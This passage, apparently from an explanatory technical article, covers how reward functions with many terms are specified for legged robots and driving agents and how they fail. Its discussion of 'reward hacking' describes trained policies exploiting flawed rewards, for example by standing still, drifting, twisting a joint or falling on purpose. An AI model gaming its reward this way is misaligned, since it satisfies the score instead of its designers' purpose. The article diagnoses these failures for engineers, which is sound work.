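# Specifying reward functions for robots with several objectives: how it is done, why it goes wrong and what makes it more reliable

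## What a robot's reward function is, and why it has many terms

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A designer writes a formula, the reward function, that gives each moment of the machine's behaviour a number. An algorithm then adjusts the machine's control program to make the total as high as possible. In "deep" reinforcement learning, the control program is a neural network. Engineers have used the method to train four-legged robots to climb stairs, cross gravel and carry loads without writing down how a leg should move.

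That formula has to capture everything the designer wants. A walking robot should go where its operator steers it, but it should also stay upright, avoid straining its motors and limit damaging vibrations, so its reward is usually the sum of many terms. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) calls giving a learning system its reward function "reward specification". Roy points out that many researchers never have to do this because they work on benchmarks that come with rewards. In a real application, how the designer specifies the reward is a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

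### The training loop

A robot's state at each time step includes its joint angles, speed and tilt, and the ground under it. The policy, the neural network that training adjusts, takes in what the robot can sense of this state and outputs an action. For a legged robot, the action is usually a set of target joint angles, which a simple controller converts into motor torques. The robot moves into a new state, and the reward function scores the step.

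Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, give the standard formal version, a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training maximises the expected value of the return, which from step n to the last step N is

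G_n = Σ γ^(k−n) r_k, summed over k from n to N.

The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setting, γ = 0.99 with 50 actions a second, for a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. With these values, a reward one second away counts for about 60% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8%, so training mainly maximises reward over the next few seconds.

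Most of the walking robots discussed here learn through proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which belongs to the family of policy-gradient algorithms. The current policy runs for a while, with some randomness in its actions. The algorithm estimates for each action whether it led to more return than usual (its "advantage", A) and then shifts the network so that the better actions become more probable. A large shift can wreck a policy that was working. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) therefore limits the shift. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the algorithm maximises the average of

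min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ),

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a common value, there is nothing to gain in one round from making a good action more than 20% likelier. PPO thus improves a policy by small steps from what it already does, and it learns only from behaviour that the robot has actually tried.

Learning this way involves too many falls for a real robot, so the robot trains in simulation, in thousands of copies at once. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran 4,096 simulated robots on one workstation graphics processor. Each copy took 24 time steps, about half a second of walking, before every update of the shared policy. After 1,500 updates, in under 20 minutes, the policy could handle stairs and slopes. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, trained a policy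 for flat ground in about four hours on a laptop. With training this fast, designers can change a reward, retrain and check the result several times a day, and much of reward design consists of repeating this cycle.

Engineers then transfer the finished policy to the real robot. Motors, sensors and floors never behave exactly as they did in simulation, a mismatch called the sim-to-real gap. Engineers usually address it by varying the simulation so widely that the real robot resembles one more variant. Rudin and colleagues randomised the ground friction, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the simulated robots every ten seconds. Their policy walked up and down real stairs, but at no more than 0.6 m/s, because the terrain map the robot built from its laser scanner was poorer than the simulated one.

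### Terms and weights

The usual reward is a weighted sum,

r = Σ w_i r_i,

in which each r_i is a reward term and each w_i its weight. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) divides the sum into a task part, which pays for following the commanded velocity, and a style part, which regularises the motion. Freitag and colleagues draw the same line between "base" and "auxiliary" rewards. The plainest names are task terms, which pay for doing the job itself, and regularisers, which shape how the robot does it.

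Yang and colleagues used the full reward below to train a controller for a four-legged robot, then ran the controller on a physical machine. A term with a negative weight is a penalty.

| Term | What it computes at each step | Weight | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | exp(−(error in horizontal velocity)²/σ) | 1.0 | task |
| Turning-rate tracking | exp(−(error in turning rate)²/σ) | 0.5 | task |
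| Vertical velocity | square of the body's up-and-down speed | −2.0 | regulariser |
| Roll and pitch rate | squared speed of rocking | −0.05 | regulariser |
| Body orientation | squared tilt away from level | −0.2 | regulariser |
| Body height | squared distance from a height of 0.36 | −1.0 | regulariser |
| Torque | sum of squared joint torques | −0.00001 | regulariser |
| Joint acceleration | sum of squared joint accelerations | −0.00000025 | regulariser |
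| Action rate | squared change since the last action | −0.01 | regulariser |
| Collision | number of unwanted contacts | −1.0 | regulariser |
| Joint limits | how far joints go past their limits | −10 | regulariser |
| Foot air time | seconds in the air minus 0.5, counted at landing | 1.0 | regulariser |
| Standstill | distance of the joints from a default pose | −0.05 | regulariser |
| Foot slip | speed of feet that are on the ground | −0.05 | regulariser |

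Two of the fourteen terms describe the task. The other twelve are there because many ways of moving satisfy those two, and most of them are bad for the robot or just ugly. With a fairly simple reward, Rudin and colleagues' simulated robots always learned to trot, but often dragged a leg or held the body unreasonably high or low. The team had to tune the weights to get a policy suitable for the real robot. Other robots needed different terms; Cassie, which has two legs, began to walk only after the team added a reward for standing on one foot.

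The weights run from 10 down to 0.00000025, a factor of forty million. Most of that spread comes from units. If each of the robot's twelve joints accelerates at 200 radians per second squared, the squares add up to 480,000, and multiplying by the smallest weight gives a penalty of 0.12. A joint that strays a hundredth of a radian past its limit has a weight of 10 applied to it, which gives a penalty of 0.1. The two penalties can therefore be about equally large, and a weight is a poor guide to a term's importance unless one knows how large the term gets in practice.

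Nobody derives these numbers from first principles, as far as the published tables show. They get passed on. Yang and colleagues built their training environment on the code that Rudin and colleagues had released five years earlier, and *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) has the same weights as the table above for turning rate, vertical velocity, rocking, body height and joint acceleration. Its torque penalty, though, is ten times as heavy. The penalty on collisions differs by a factor of a thousand between Rudin and colleagues (0.001) and Yang and colleagues (1.0), with velocity tracking at 1 in both, and both rewards produced robots that walk. (Rudin and colleagues also multiply every weight by the length of a time step. This rescales the whole reward and leaves the balance between terms alone.)

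Longer rewards are harder to check. Zhong and colleagues list 17 terms for locomotion alone, not counting those for the arm. Two of them, for excessive force on the feet and for movement of feet that should be planted, are described as penalties, yet both have a weight of +4.0, which taken literally would reward the robot for sliding its feet. The minus sign may be in the code, or the table may contain an error.

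### A robot with three gaits

An invented example, small enough to work out by hand, makes the later arguments easier to follow. An operator tells a four-legged robot to walk at 1 m/s. Its reward has one task term and one regulariser:

r = exp(−(1−v)²/0.25) − λ × effort,

where v is the robot's speed in metres per second and λ is the weight on effort. The tracking term has weight 1 and the same shape and width as the one in Rudin and colleagues' table. The robot has only three behaviours to choose from, and effort is in arbitrary units per time step.

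| Behaviour | Speed (m/s) | Tracking term | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Shuffle | 0.2 | 0.077 | 80 |
| Walk | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The shuffle takes four fifths of the effort of walking but earns under 8% of the tracking reward. Which behaviour earns the most overall depends on λ, which has not been set yet.

### Several objectives without a sum

A robot's objectives don't have to be added into a single reward. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a vector reward, which returns one number per objective at each step. A policy then has a value vector, which contains its expected discounted total for each objective. Keeping the numbers separate is useful even when training needs a single one, because people can see the trade-off behind a decision and dispute it. In the paper's example,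 a household robot has smashed a vase. A system with one overall score can only report that swerving would have lowered the score by some amount. With separate scores, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but added half a percentage point to the risk of running into the dog.

Vectors cannot always be ranked from best to worst. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so improving on any of them in one objective means doing worse in another. With effort counted as a negative, the three behaviours of the example have the values (0.018, 0), (0.077, −80) and (1, −100). None dominates another, since each gain in tracking takes more effort, and all three lie on the front. A clumsier shuffle with an effort of 110 would not be on the front,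 because walking tracks better and takes less effort.

To pick one point from the front, someone has to decide how much effort a given amount of tracking is worth. Scalarisation is any rule that sets this trade-off by turning the vector into a single number. The usual rule is a weighted sum, although some points on a front may not score highest under any choice of weights.

Nearly all the robots in this literature are trained on one fixed weighted sum of reward terms, which yields one policy and one trade-off. Freitag and colleagues use this approach and contrast it with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which typically looks for a set of policies spread along the Pareto front (or one policy that takes the weights as an input), so that somebody can choose after seeing the options. Hayes and colleagues say the choice between these approaches depends on what the designer knows. A single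 policy is enough if the preferences are known in advance and unlikely to change, but a set is better if they are unknown or may shift. Hayes and colleagues also object to engineers fixing the weights beforehand, because the engineers must guess both other people's preferences and how the weights will affect the behaviour.

### A wrong reward and a failed search

A policy can earn more reward than another and still do the task worse, so a designer also needs a task metric, a measure of success that isn't used in training. Yang and colleagues measured the share of 15-second runs in which the robot covered 10 metres without falling. Across 25 combinations of payload and terrain, their policy succeeded in about 87% of runs and a rival method called RMA in about 82%, although RMA earned slightly more reward per step.

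Suppose now that the robot of the example finishes training and stands still. There are two quite different explanations.

A reward function is misspecified when the behaviour that maximises it is not the behaviour the designer wants. If λ is large enough, standing still earns the most reward, and a training algorithm that produces a motionless robot is working correctly. Longer training or a better algorithm will only produce that result more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward.

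In an optimisation failure, walking would get the highest reward, but training has settled on a behaviour that gets less. This happens easily because an untrained robot flails, which incurs effort penalties from the first step, while the tracking term gives almost no reward until the robot gets near the commanded speed. Small improvements in reward therefore lead towards keeping still. Once the robot rarely moves, PPO has no walking to learn from. The reward function may be fine in this case, and the remedy is to change what the robot experiences early in training, how much it explores or when the penalties are introduced.

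Lowering λ may get the robot moving in either case, which is one reason people confuse the two. But it is the wrong fix for an optimisation failure, because the robot could have learned to move with less effort under the original λ. A better test is to score the desired behaviour with the same reward. If a walking gait from any source, such as an older controller or a training run with λ at zero, collects more return than the learned policy, the search failed, and if it collects less, the reward is wrong.

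In experiments by Freitag and colleagues, training on the full reward from the start missed policies that scored higher on that same reward. On four simulated manipulation tasks, they compared this method with training on the task terms first and the full reward afterwards. With a quarter of the weight on the regularisers, the two-stage method raised success from 62.1% to 97.6% and the average score on the full reward from 0.282 to 0.349. Roy's thesis names inefficient learning and misaligned behaviour as separate results of a poor reward.

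The robotics literature often uses "reward hacking" for both misspecified rewards and local optima, where training gets stuck. Strictly, the phrase means that a policy earns high reward while failing the designer's purpose, which points to a fault in the reward. Freitag and colleagues apply it to a robot that saves energy by staying put, which they treat as a local optimum. They also mention environments where the policy trained on the full reward from the start earned more total reward by exploiting the regularisers without learning the task, which looks much more like misspecification. So to tell which problem a paper has fixed when it reports fixing reward hacking, a reader has to check whether the unwanted behaviour earned more or less reward than the wanted one.

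## Stating the requirements and the measure of success first

A designer needs to write the task metric before the first reward term, because without it they cannot call a reward wrong. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends starting from the simplest set of outcomes that separate better runs from worse ones. For a delivery robot, these might be whether the parcel arrived, how long it took and whether the robot hit anybody. The outcomes should not specify the method. For example, "cross the gravel without falling" is an outcome, but "lift each foot eight centimetres" is a guess about how to achieve it that may be wrong on some floors.

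### Sorting the requirements

A robot usually has several kinds of requirements, which need different treatment. Some quantities, such as speed accuracy, should be as high as possible. Others only have to stay within a limit. For example, once a joint is within its range, moving it further inside brings no benefit. Style requirements describe how the motion should look or feel, and most designers would give up a little style for better performance. A requirement can also have priority, which means that no gain elsewhere makes up for failing it.

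For the walking robot, the sorting might look like this.

| Requirement | How to check it on a recorded run | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the speed command | average gap between commanded and actual speed | maximise accuracy |
| Save energy | energy used per metre travelled | maximise efficiency |
| Protect the joints | no joint goes past its stop | limit |
| Spare the motors | peak torque stays below the rated value | limit |
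| Move smoothly | size of the change between successive actions, and a person watching the video | style |
| Stay upright | no contact by the body, hips or thighs | priority over speed and energy |

The middle column takes the most work. The check for staying upright comes from *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), which turns the vague requirement that the robot "remain alive" into something a simulator can detect. In that paper's reward, being alive has a weight of 0.75 and tracking the commanded speed has a weight of 7, so a reader can't tell from the weights that staying upright comes first. The low weight need not be a mistake, because if a fall also ends the run, the robot loses the reward it would have earned afterwards.

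Published rewards often blur these kinds. *Learning to Walk With Less* puts its penalties for unsafe contacts, when it uses them, in the style part of the reward, beside the penalties for jerky motion. *Around the World* (2026), on a 270-gram four-legged robot, groups its terms under task, posture and style, and smoothness and effort, and counts survival as part of the task. Either grouping is workable as bookkeeping. The trouble starts when all the groups go into one sum, because a limit then becomes a penalty that the robot can pay for with enough speed. (Some training methods enforce limits directly; a later section covers them.)

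A designer who turns every wish into a reward term also ends up with many terms. In *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026), the reward for each first-stage policy had between 18 and 34 terms, with an average of 26. A later training stage covered 22 tasks with 32 terms in total. So few were enough because another part of the training kept the policy's movements close to those of the first-stage policies, so the reward no longer had to describe good movement from scratch. The team's impression was that these rewards were quicker to tune, but they report no measurement of this.

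### Keeping the metric out of the reward

The simplest reason to keep a metric separate from the reward is that designers constantly change the reward's weights, and each change alters the scale on which they judge progress. Doubling every weight, for example, doubles the robot's score without changing how it walks. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) reports this problem in a long series of experiments in which an AI agent revised the reward of a four-legged robot. Total reward was a misleading guide across different weightings. The policies with the lowest velocity error, a measure that doesn't depend on the weights, came from moderate tracking weights rather than the strongest ones.

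Training on the metric itself rarely works for robots, although in principle it is the cleanest way to avoid the problem. Suppose the reward is 1 if the robot covers ten metres in 15 seconds without falling, and 0 otherwise. Untrained robots all fall and score 0, so PPO has nothing to reinforce. Even a lucky success gives the algorithm only one number for 750 actions (at 50 a second), and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the end of the run is discounted to about 0.05% of its value for the first action. Designers therefore train on denser signals, such as speed at every step, and keep the sparse metric for judging the result.

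Dense signals can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Knox gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal square on a grid as fast as possible. A reward of −1 per step until arrival works, because the total is the travel time with a minus sign. A reward of +1 for each step towards the goal fails, because the total is the number of steps taken towards the goal, and an agent that paces back and forth forever earns more than one that arrives. Knox advises writing the reward that measures outcomes first, putting any hints, such as rewards for progress, in a second function, and plotting both totals during training. If the total with hints rises while the other falls, the hints are causing the problem.

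The metric should also leave out the discount factor, even if the training algorithm needs one to learn stably. Knox points out that people don't value outcomes by exponential discounting, and that a discounted total is harder to interpret.

### An audit of driving rewards

A designer can find the consequences of skipping this step with pencil and paper. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) applied eight sanity checks to published rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers from leading venues and worked out the complete reward and problem definition for ten. They had to correspond with the researchers because nine of those ten papers had left out details.

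The check that Knox considers most powerful compares two trajectories (complete runs) that everybody would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked, which is useless but better than crashing. Knox's example gives +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that completes four stretches and then crashes gets +3, while the parked car gets 0, so this reward function fails the check.

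This comparison was possible for nine of the rewards, and seven of them gave the crash the higher total. One came with the CARLA driving simulator in 2017. As Knox lists it, the reward gives 1 for each unit of distance gained and multiplies collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.000002.

Arriving safely normally earns more than crashing or staying put, so cars trained on these rewards would not necessarily crash on purpose. The ranking of those two outcomes matters when the car cannot arrive safely and must choose between a risky attempt and staying put.

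A reward can also get the order right and still accept far too many crashes. Suppose that arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, the figures in another of Knox's examples. A policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes once in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it outranks staying parked. The crash probability q at which the two are equal, the indifference point, solves

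10(1 − q) − 50q = 0,

which gives q = 1/6. Under this reward, driving is worthwhile as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. If a trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, six trips cover 55 km, so the reward implies that one crash per 55 km is acceptable. Knox and colleagues made the same conversion for the published rewards and set the results against crash rates for American drivers, including an estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

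A designer can also start from an acceptable crash rate and work back to the penalty. If they will accept one crash per million kilometres, q needs to be about 1 in 100,000, and the crash penalty then has to be about 1,000,000. A penalty this large is awkward in training. For example, some training code clips each reward to a fixed range, and if the range is −1 to 1, the penalty for a crash becomes the same size as the reward for an arrival. So when the acceptable rate is this low, it is more natural to state the requirement as a limit on crashes than as a penalty.

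Small terms can also shift the exchange rate. A 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues, for crossing intersections with a blocked view, passed the crash-or-park comparison. It gives +1 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every time step. Suppose a crossing takes 50 steps, a collision happens after 25, and a car that never moves runs out of time after 200. The returns are then 0.5, −10.25 and −2, and attempting the crossing beats waiting as long as fewer than 23% of attempts end in a collision. If the car that never moves got 0 instead of −2, that threshold would be under 5%, so the small step penalty accounts for most of the tolerance for collisions.

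Making this comparison for a walking robot takes a few minutes. In the example with three gaits, suppose the weight on effort is zero, a fall ends the run and rewards are not discounted. At 50 steps a second, walking for five seconds and then falling earns 250, while standing still for 15 seconds earns about 14. If the operator would rather have a motionless robot than a broken one, the penalty for falling has to be more than 236, which isn't obvious from looking at the terms one at a time.

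Other checks are for missing or redundant quantities, loopholes that let a policy raise its return while driving worse, and hints about how to drive mixed into the reward, such as a bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane. Thirteen of the 19 papers had such hints. Among the eight that Knox and colleagues could examine fully, none described the hints separately from the real objective. Three of the eight used accumulated reward as their performance measure, which left no independent way to detect errors in the reward.

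The sample is small, and the rewards date from around 2017 to 2020. They come from research papers, so they are poor evidence about cars on the road. The underlying difficulty was still there in 2024, when Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner published *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. They sort driving objectives into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, note that these partly conflict and differ in priority, and list the way rewards combine them among the main limitations.

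### Tests in place of a reward

If the requirements are already written as checks on a recorded run, perhaps the designer can let an algorithm work out the reward from them. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026) does this with two kinds of test. A pass-fail test takes a whole trajectory and returns 1 or 0, depending, for example, on whether the robot's body stayed above a given height. An indicative test returns a number, such as the average height. The goal is to pass every pass-fail test, and the indicative tests help the policy reach it.

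Paying the policy for the number of tests passed would bring back the sparse-signal problem, since most small changes in behaviour leave the count unchanged. The method instead learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of recorded trajectories:

1. If both trajectories pass every test, they tie.
2. Otherwise the one that passes more tests wins.
3. If they pass equally many, the algorithm goes through the tests from the hardest to the easiest, judged by how often past runs have passed them. The first test that only one trajectory passes decides.
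4. If that settles nothing, the indicative tests decide in the same way, starting with the one on which training has made the least progress.

A neural network then learns to turn the indicative results of a trajectory into a return R, so that the winners get higher values. It treats the probability that trajectory 1 is better than trajectory 2 as

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

A second network spreads each trajectory's return over its steps to give an ordinary reward. The policy trains on this reward while the two networks keep updating it. Yu and colleagues also prove that training brings the policy closer to passing everything if a trajectory closer to that goal never gets a lower return than one further away. The proof covers one family of algorithms, and the comparison procedure above is a heuristic that may not meet this condition.

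They compared the method with the benchmark's handcrafted rewards on four simulated tasks, using ten random seeds for each. An extended version of the paper, *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025), reports each metric separately. The results for a two-legged figure learning to run were as follows.

| Metric | Target | Handcrafted reward | Learned from tests (better of two variants on speed) |
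|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness (cosine of torso angle) | at least 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Torso height | at least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| Speed | at least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 |

The runner trained with the handcrafted reward was more upright than required but too low, even though the reward formula gives height three times the weight of uprightness. The test-driven runner met both posture targets at nearly the same speed. Stating the targets as limits should have this effect, because exceeding the uprightness target brings no benefit and training can work on height instead.

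The evidence, all of it from simulation, is weaker on other points. No method reached its speed target on any of the three running tasks. In a separate experiment with the same thresholds for speed and torso angle, the test-driven runner averaged 7.34, so its speed differed more between experiments than the methods' speeds differed in the table. The test-driven method learned more slowly at the start, and with PPO it fell well short of the handcrafted rewards on some tasks.

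The designer still has to choose what to measure, write both sorts of test and set the thresholds, which now determine the trade-off between objectives as the weights used to. A threshold is easier to discuss than a weight because it is in units that an operator understands, but setting it stricter than necessary can slow the robot down. With the speed target at 8, tightening the requirement on the torso from 0.9 to 0.99 cut the average speed from 7.34 to 5.55.

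### What only training can reveal

Nobody can write a complete specification in advance, and the test-driven runner is a good example. The runner met its targets for average posture, but its height, angle and speed varied more during a run than those of the runner trained on the handcrafted reward. No test measured steadiness. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a test of the variance in height, which is easy once somebody has noticed the problem.

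On paper, designers can catch errors that they already know enough to recognise, such as a requirement with no measurement, a reward that ranks a crash above a parked car, or an absurd trade-off between falls and progress. They can't list the odd behaviours that nobody thought to forbid, such as the leg-dragging of Rudin and colleagues' early walkers. They also can't tell whether the targets are achievable or how much a stricter posture would slow the robot, since both depend on what the robot's body can do. And some outcomes that people care about have no sensor to measure them, as Knox acknowledges.

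In Knox's design procedure, the designer starts from outcomes, writes a simple formula, tunes it until it ranks outcomes as the designer does, and then moves on to evaluation, returning to an earlier step whenever something new turns up. Knox offers this as a sketch and says that the field has no established best practices yet. When training exposes a missing requirement, the designer should add it to the metric before changing the reward, and then score the earlier policies again, since one of them may already satisfy it.

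## Choosing the form of each reward term

Once the requirements and the task metric exist, the designer turns each requirement into a formula, and there is nearly always more than one candidate. "Follow the commanded speed" could become a penalty on the squared error, a penalty on the absolute error, or a bounded bonus that peaks at zero error. All three give the highest reward at zero error, but they differ in how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. This difference strongly affects learning when the algorithm improves a policy in small steps.

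### Squares, absolute values and exponentials

The table shows how much reward a robot loses for an error e under each form. Every term has a weight of 1, and the exponential has the same width as in the three-gait example.

| Error e | Squared: e² | Absolute value of e | Exponential: 1 − exp(−e²/0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.982 |
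| 3 | 9 | 3 | 1.000 |

Large errors dominate a squared penalty. This suits quantities such as torque and joint acceleration, where extreme values cause the damage. But an untrained robot produces extreme values all the time, and a joint that accelerates ten times as hard as it should incurs a hundred times the penalty, which can outweigh the task terms early in training.

An exponential term can lower the reward by at most its weight, so a large error at one moment cannot outweigh the rest of the reward. This makes it a popular choice for tracking. However, the exponential is nearly flat far from the target, so errors of 2 and 3 earn almost the same reward, and a robot that far off gets almost no signal about which way to improve.

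An absolute-value penalty grows at the same rate whether the error is small or large. Of the three forms, only this one still gives a strong incentive to correct small errors, but it also penalizes wobble that the robot can't avoid. A walking robot, for example, speeds up and slows down within each stride, so it would incur some penalty at almost every step.

Limits need a different shape, usually a one-sided penalty that starts at a threshold, because a quantity safely inside its range should incur no penalty. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90-centimetre humanoid robot to climb, vault and cross stepping stones. They penalise only the part of a foot's acceleration above 30 m/s², and add this excess to a running total that fades over about 0.06 seconds. At 50 steps a second, each step keeps 72% of the previous total, so the penalties from a single hard landing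 add up to about 3.5 times its one-step value. According to the team, this leads the policy to slow each foot before it touches down.

A one-sided penalty is zero until its threshold is crossed, so a policy may settle just below the threshold, with no margin for the differences between simulation and hardware. Chen and colleagues' joint-limit penalty avoids this by applying to any joint that is near its limit and still moving towards it.

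### Why a robot told to stand still creeps forward

The flat top of the exponential causes a fault that is easy to derive. Suppose the operator commands a speed of zero and the robot drifts forward at a small speed v. The tracking term pays exp(−v²/σ²), where σ sets the width. Let g(v) stand for everything else that drifting does to the return. Stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still, for example, in which case g rises with v. The total is

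f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v).

For small v, the exponential is approximately 1 − v²/σ², so the loss is roughly proportional to v². The gain from g is roughly g′(0) × v, where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Halving v therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter but the gain only to about half. If the slope is positive, however small, the gain exceeds the loss at low enough speeds, so the best speed is not zero.

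The approximation also gives a drift of about g′(0)σ²/2. When σ² is 0.25 and the gain is 0.5 per metre per second, the robot earns the most reward at about 0.06 m/s, where it gains 0.031 and loses 0.016.

Narrowing the exponential reduces the drift without removing it, and leaves a robot that is standing still with even less reward to guide it into walking. Halving the width cuts the drift to about 0.016 m/s, but it also cuts the tracking reward for standing still under a command of 1 m/s from 0.018 to 0.0000001.

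An absolute-value penalty fixes this problem. Adding −λ|v| changes the slope of the reward just above zero to g′(0) − λ, which is negative when λ is larger than g′(0). Any small drift then lowers the total reward. In the example, a λ above 0.5 is enough.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) states this argument as a formal proposition and reports the fault in a simulated humanoid. With σ = 0.5, the tracking term still gave 0.85 of its maximum at a drift of 0.2 m/s, and the policy crept forward whenever the command was zero. Bora added a penalty on the absolute value of the body's velocity, with a weight of 1.5, that applies only under a zero command. Measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. The paper does not report the earlier drift, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

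This is a single author's study of one simulated robot, trained from one random seed, and nobody has checked its numbers on hardware. The derivation doesn't depend on experiments, though, and it also applies to squared penalties because they are just as flat at zero. It proves only that standing still earns more reward than drifting slowly, so some quite different behaviour could still earn more than either.

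Chen and colleagues' term for keeping the torso upright has a similar ingredient. If g is the horizontal part of the gravity direction as the robot's body senses it, which is zero when the robot is upright, the term is

exp(−2g²) + 0.1 exp(−g).

The second part keeps a steady slope as the lean approaches zero. At a lean of about 3 degrees (g = 0.05), each part falls by about 0.005, even though the second has only a tenth of the weight. At smaller leans, the second part provides most of the correction.

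### A joint that no term covers

When a reward leaves out a quantity, one of its other terms nearly always depends on that quantity slightly. Training then keeps changing the quantity for as long as doing so improves that term, even past a sensible value.

Bora's humanoid has a waist joint that turns the torso. For training on rough ground, Bora removed the penalty on this joint because the settings came from a different robot, which turns at the hips. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit at every time step. This policy still logged a higher average reward than the one Bora trained after correcting the fault (27.4 against 25.7), and the robot fell in fewer runs (2.8% against 5.3%).

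The two rewards are not strictly comparable, since the reward function changed between the runs. The difference in falls is harder to dismiss, because twisting the torso may really have made this robot steadier. A designer whose task metric counted only falls and speed would have had reason to keep the twisted policy. The specification lacked a requirement about posture, and a log of joint angles or a few seconds of video would have revealed the omission.

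The usual fix is a squared penalty on the distance from a rest angle, μ(q − q₀)². If the rest of the reward pulls the joint in one direction with a constant slope a, the joint settles where the two balance, at q₀ + a/(2μ). A heavier penalty brings the joint closer to the rest angle but never all the way, for the same reason that the exponential permits drift. In Bora's final version, the operator commands a waist angle, which is zero half the time, and an exponential term rewards matching it. When commanded to 34 degrees, one early policy held the waist between 28 and 36 degrees. Bora recommends that every joint with a motor have either a penalty or a commanded target, plus a barrier at its limits.

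A tracking term can also fail because its target is physically impossible. Bora wrote a reference motion, a sequence of joint angles for the policy to imitate, in which the humanoid stands on one leg. Every angle was within its limits, but in the lifted pose the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so the robot would topple. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none got the robot to lift its foot. The robot could best stay near the reference without falling by keeping both feet down. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees brought the centre of mass to within 2 centimetres of where it had to be, and the robot could then hold its foot clear by playing the motion back, without any learning. Checking the balance of a target pose takes a few lines of geometry, so it makes sense to do it before changing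 the reward.

### Falls, survival bonuses and the end of a run

Training code normally ends a run when the robot falls. This rule doesn't appear in the table of reward terms, but it can outweigh all of them, because a robot that falls loses all its later rewards. Falling lowers the robot's total reward if those later rewards would have been positive and raises it if they would have been negative.

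Suppose every step costs 0.1, as it might for an untrained robot that pays for effort and jerkiness and earns almost nothing from tracking. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing for ever costs

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

Falling after ten steps costs

0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 0.96.

The quick fall incurs a tenth of the penalty, so training teaches the robot to throw itself down. On video, the robot looks as if it has not learned to balance. A designer may respond by training it for longer or increasing the effort penalty, but a heavier penalty makes the fault worse.

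One repair is a penalty for falling. It has to be larger than 10 here, because by falling the robot avoids future negative rewards that total exactly 10. With any smaller penalty, even one much larger than the other terms, falling at once still gives the highest return. The alternative is a survival bonus, a fixed reward for each step that the robot stays up. Any bonus above 0.1 per step makes staying up worthwhile.

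But a survival bonus also rewards a robot for doing nothing. In the example with three gaits, if the weight on effort is zero and the robot can walk but still falls about once a second (a 2% chance per time step), its expected return is about 34 for walking and 1.8 for standing still. A survival bonus of 1 per time step raises these returns to 67 and 102. Standing still becomes the better option once the bonus exceeds about 0.48. A robot that could walk without falling would get a higher return from walking whatever the size of the bonus, so the behaviour that maximises the reward may be fine. But a robot early in training falls often, so it gets a higher return from standing still than from practising.

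Runs also end for reasons unrelated to the robot's behaviour, mostly because time runs out. If the training code treats such an ending as a fall, the algorithm learns that reward stops at a moment the policy can neither observe nor affect. The standard correction, called bootstrapping, adds an estimate of the reward the robot would have collected if the run had continued. Chen and colleagues set this correction separately for each type of ending.

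| What ends the run | How training treats it |
|---|---|
| The time limit | bootstraps |
| The robot leaves its patch of terrain | bootstraps |
| A joint turns faster than 50 radians per second | bootstraps, as a guard against numerical errors |
| The torso touches something with more than 1 newton of force | failure |
| The body accelerates at more than 40 m/s² | failure |
| The body tilts more than 63° | failure, with a 1% chance per step |

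The last rule gives a tipping robot an average of 100 steps, or two seconds, to recover, so the policy gets some practice at recovering. In a random tenth of the simulated robots, contacts and impacts do not end the run. The joint-speed rule needs some care if copied, because an ending that bootstraps carries no penalty. In principle, a robot about to fall could lose less reward by first spinning a joint past the speed threshold. Counting how often trained policies trigger each ending would show whether this happens.

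### Halting in front of an obstacle

On their hardest terrain, the policies that Chen and colleagues trained from scratch tended to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. They report that with an exponential tracking reward alone, the robot kept stopping and never crossed.

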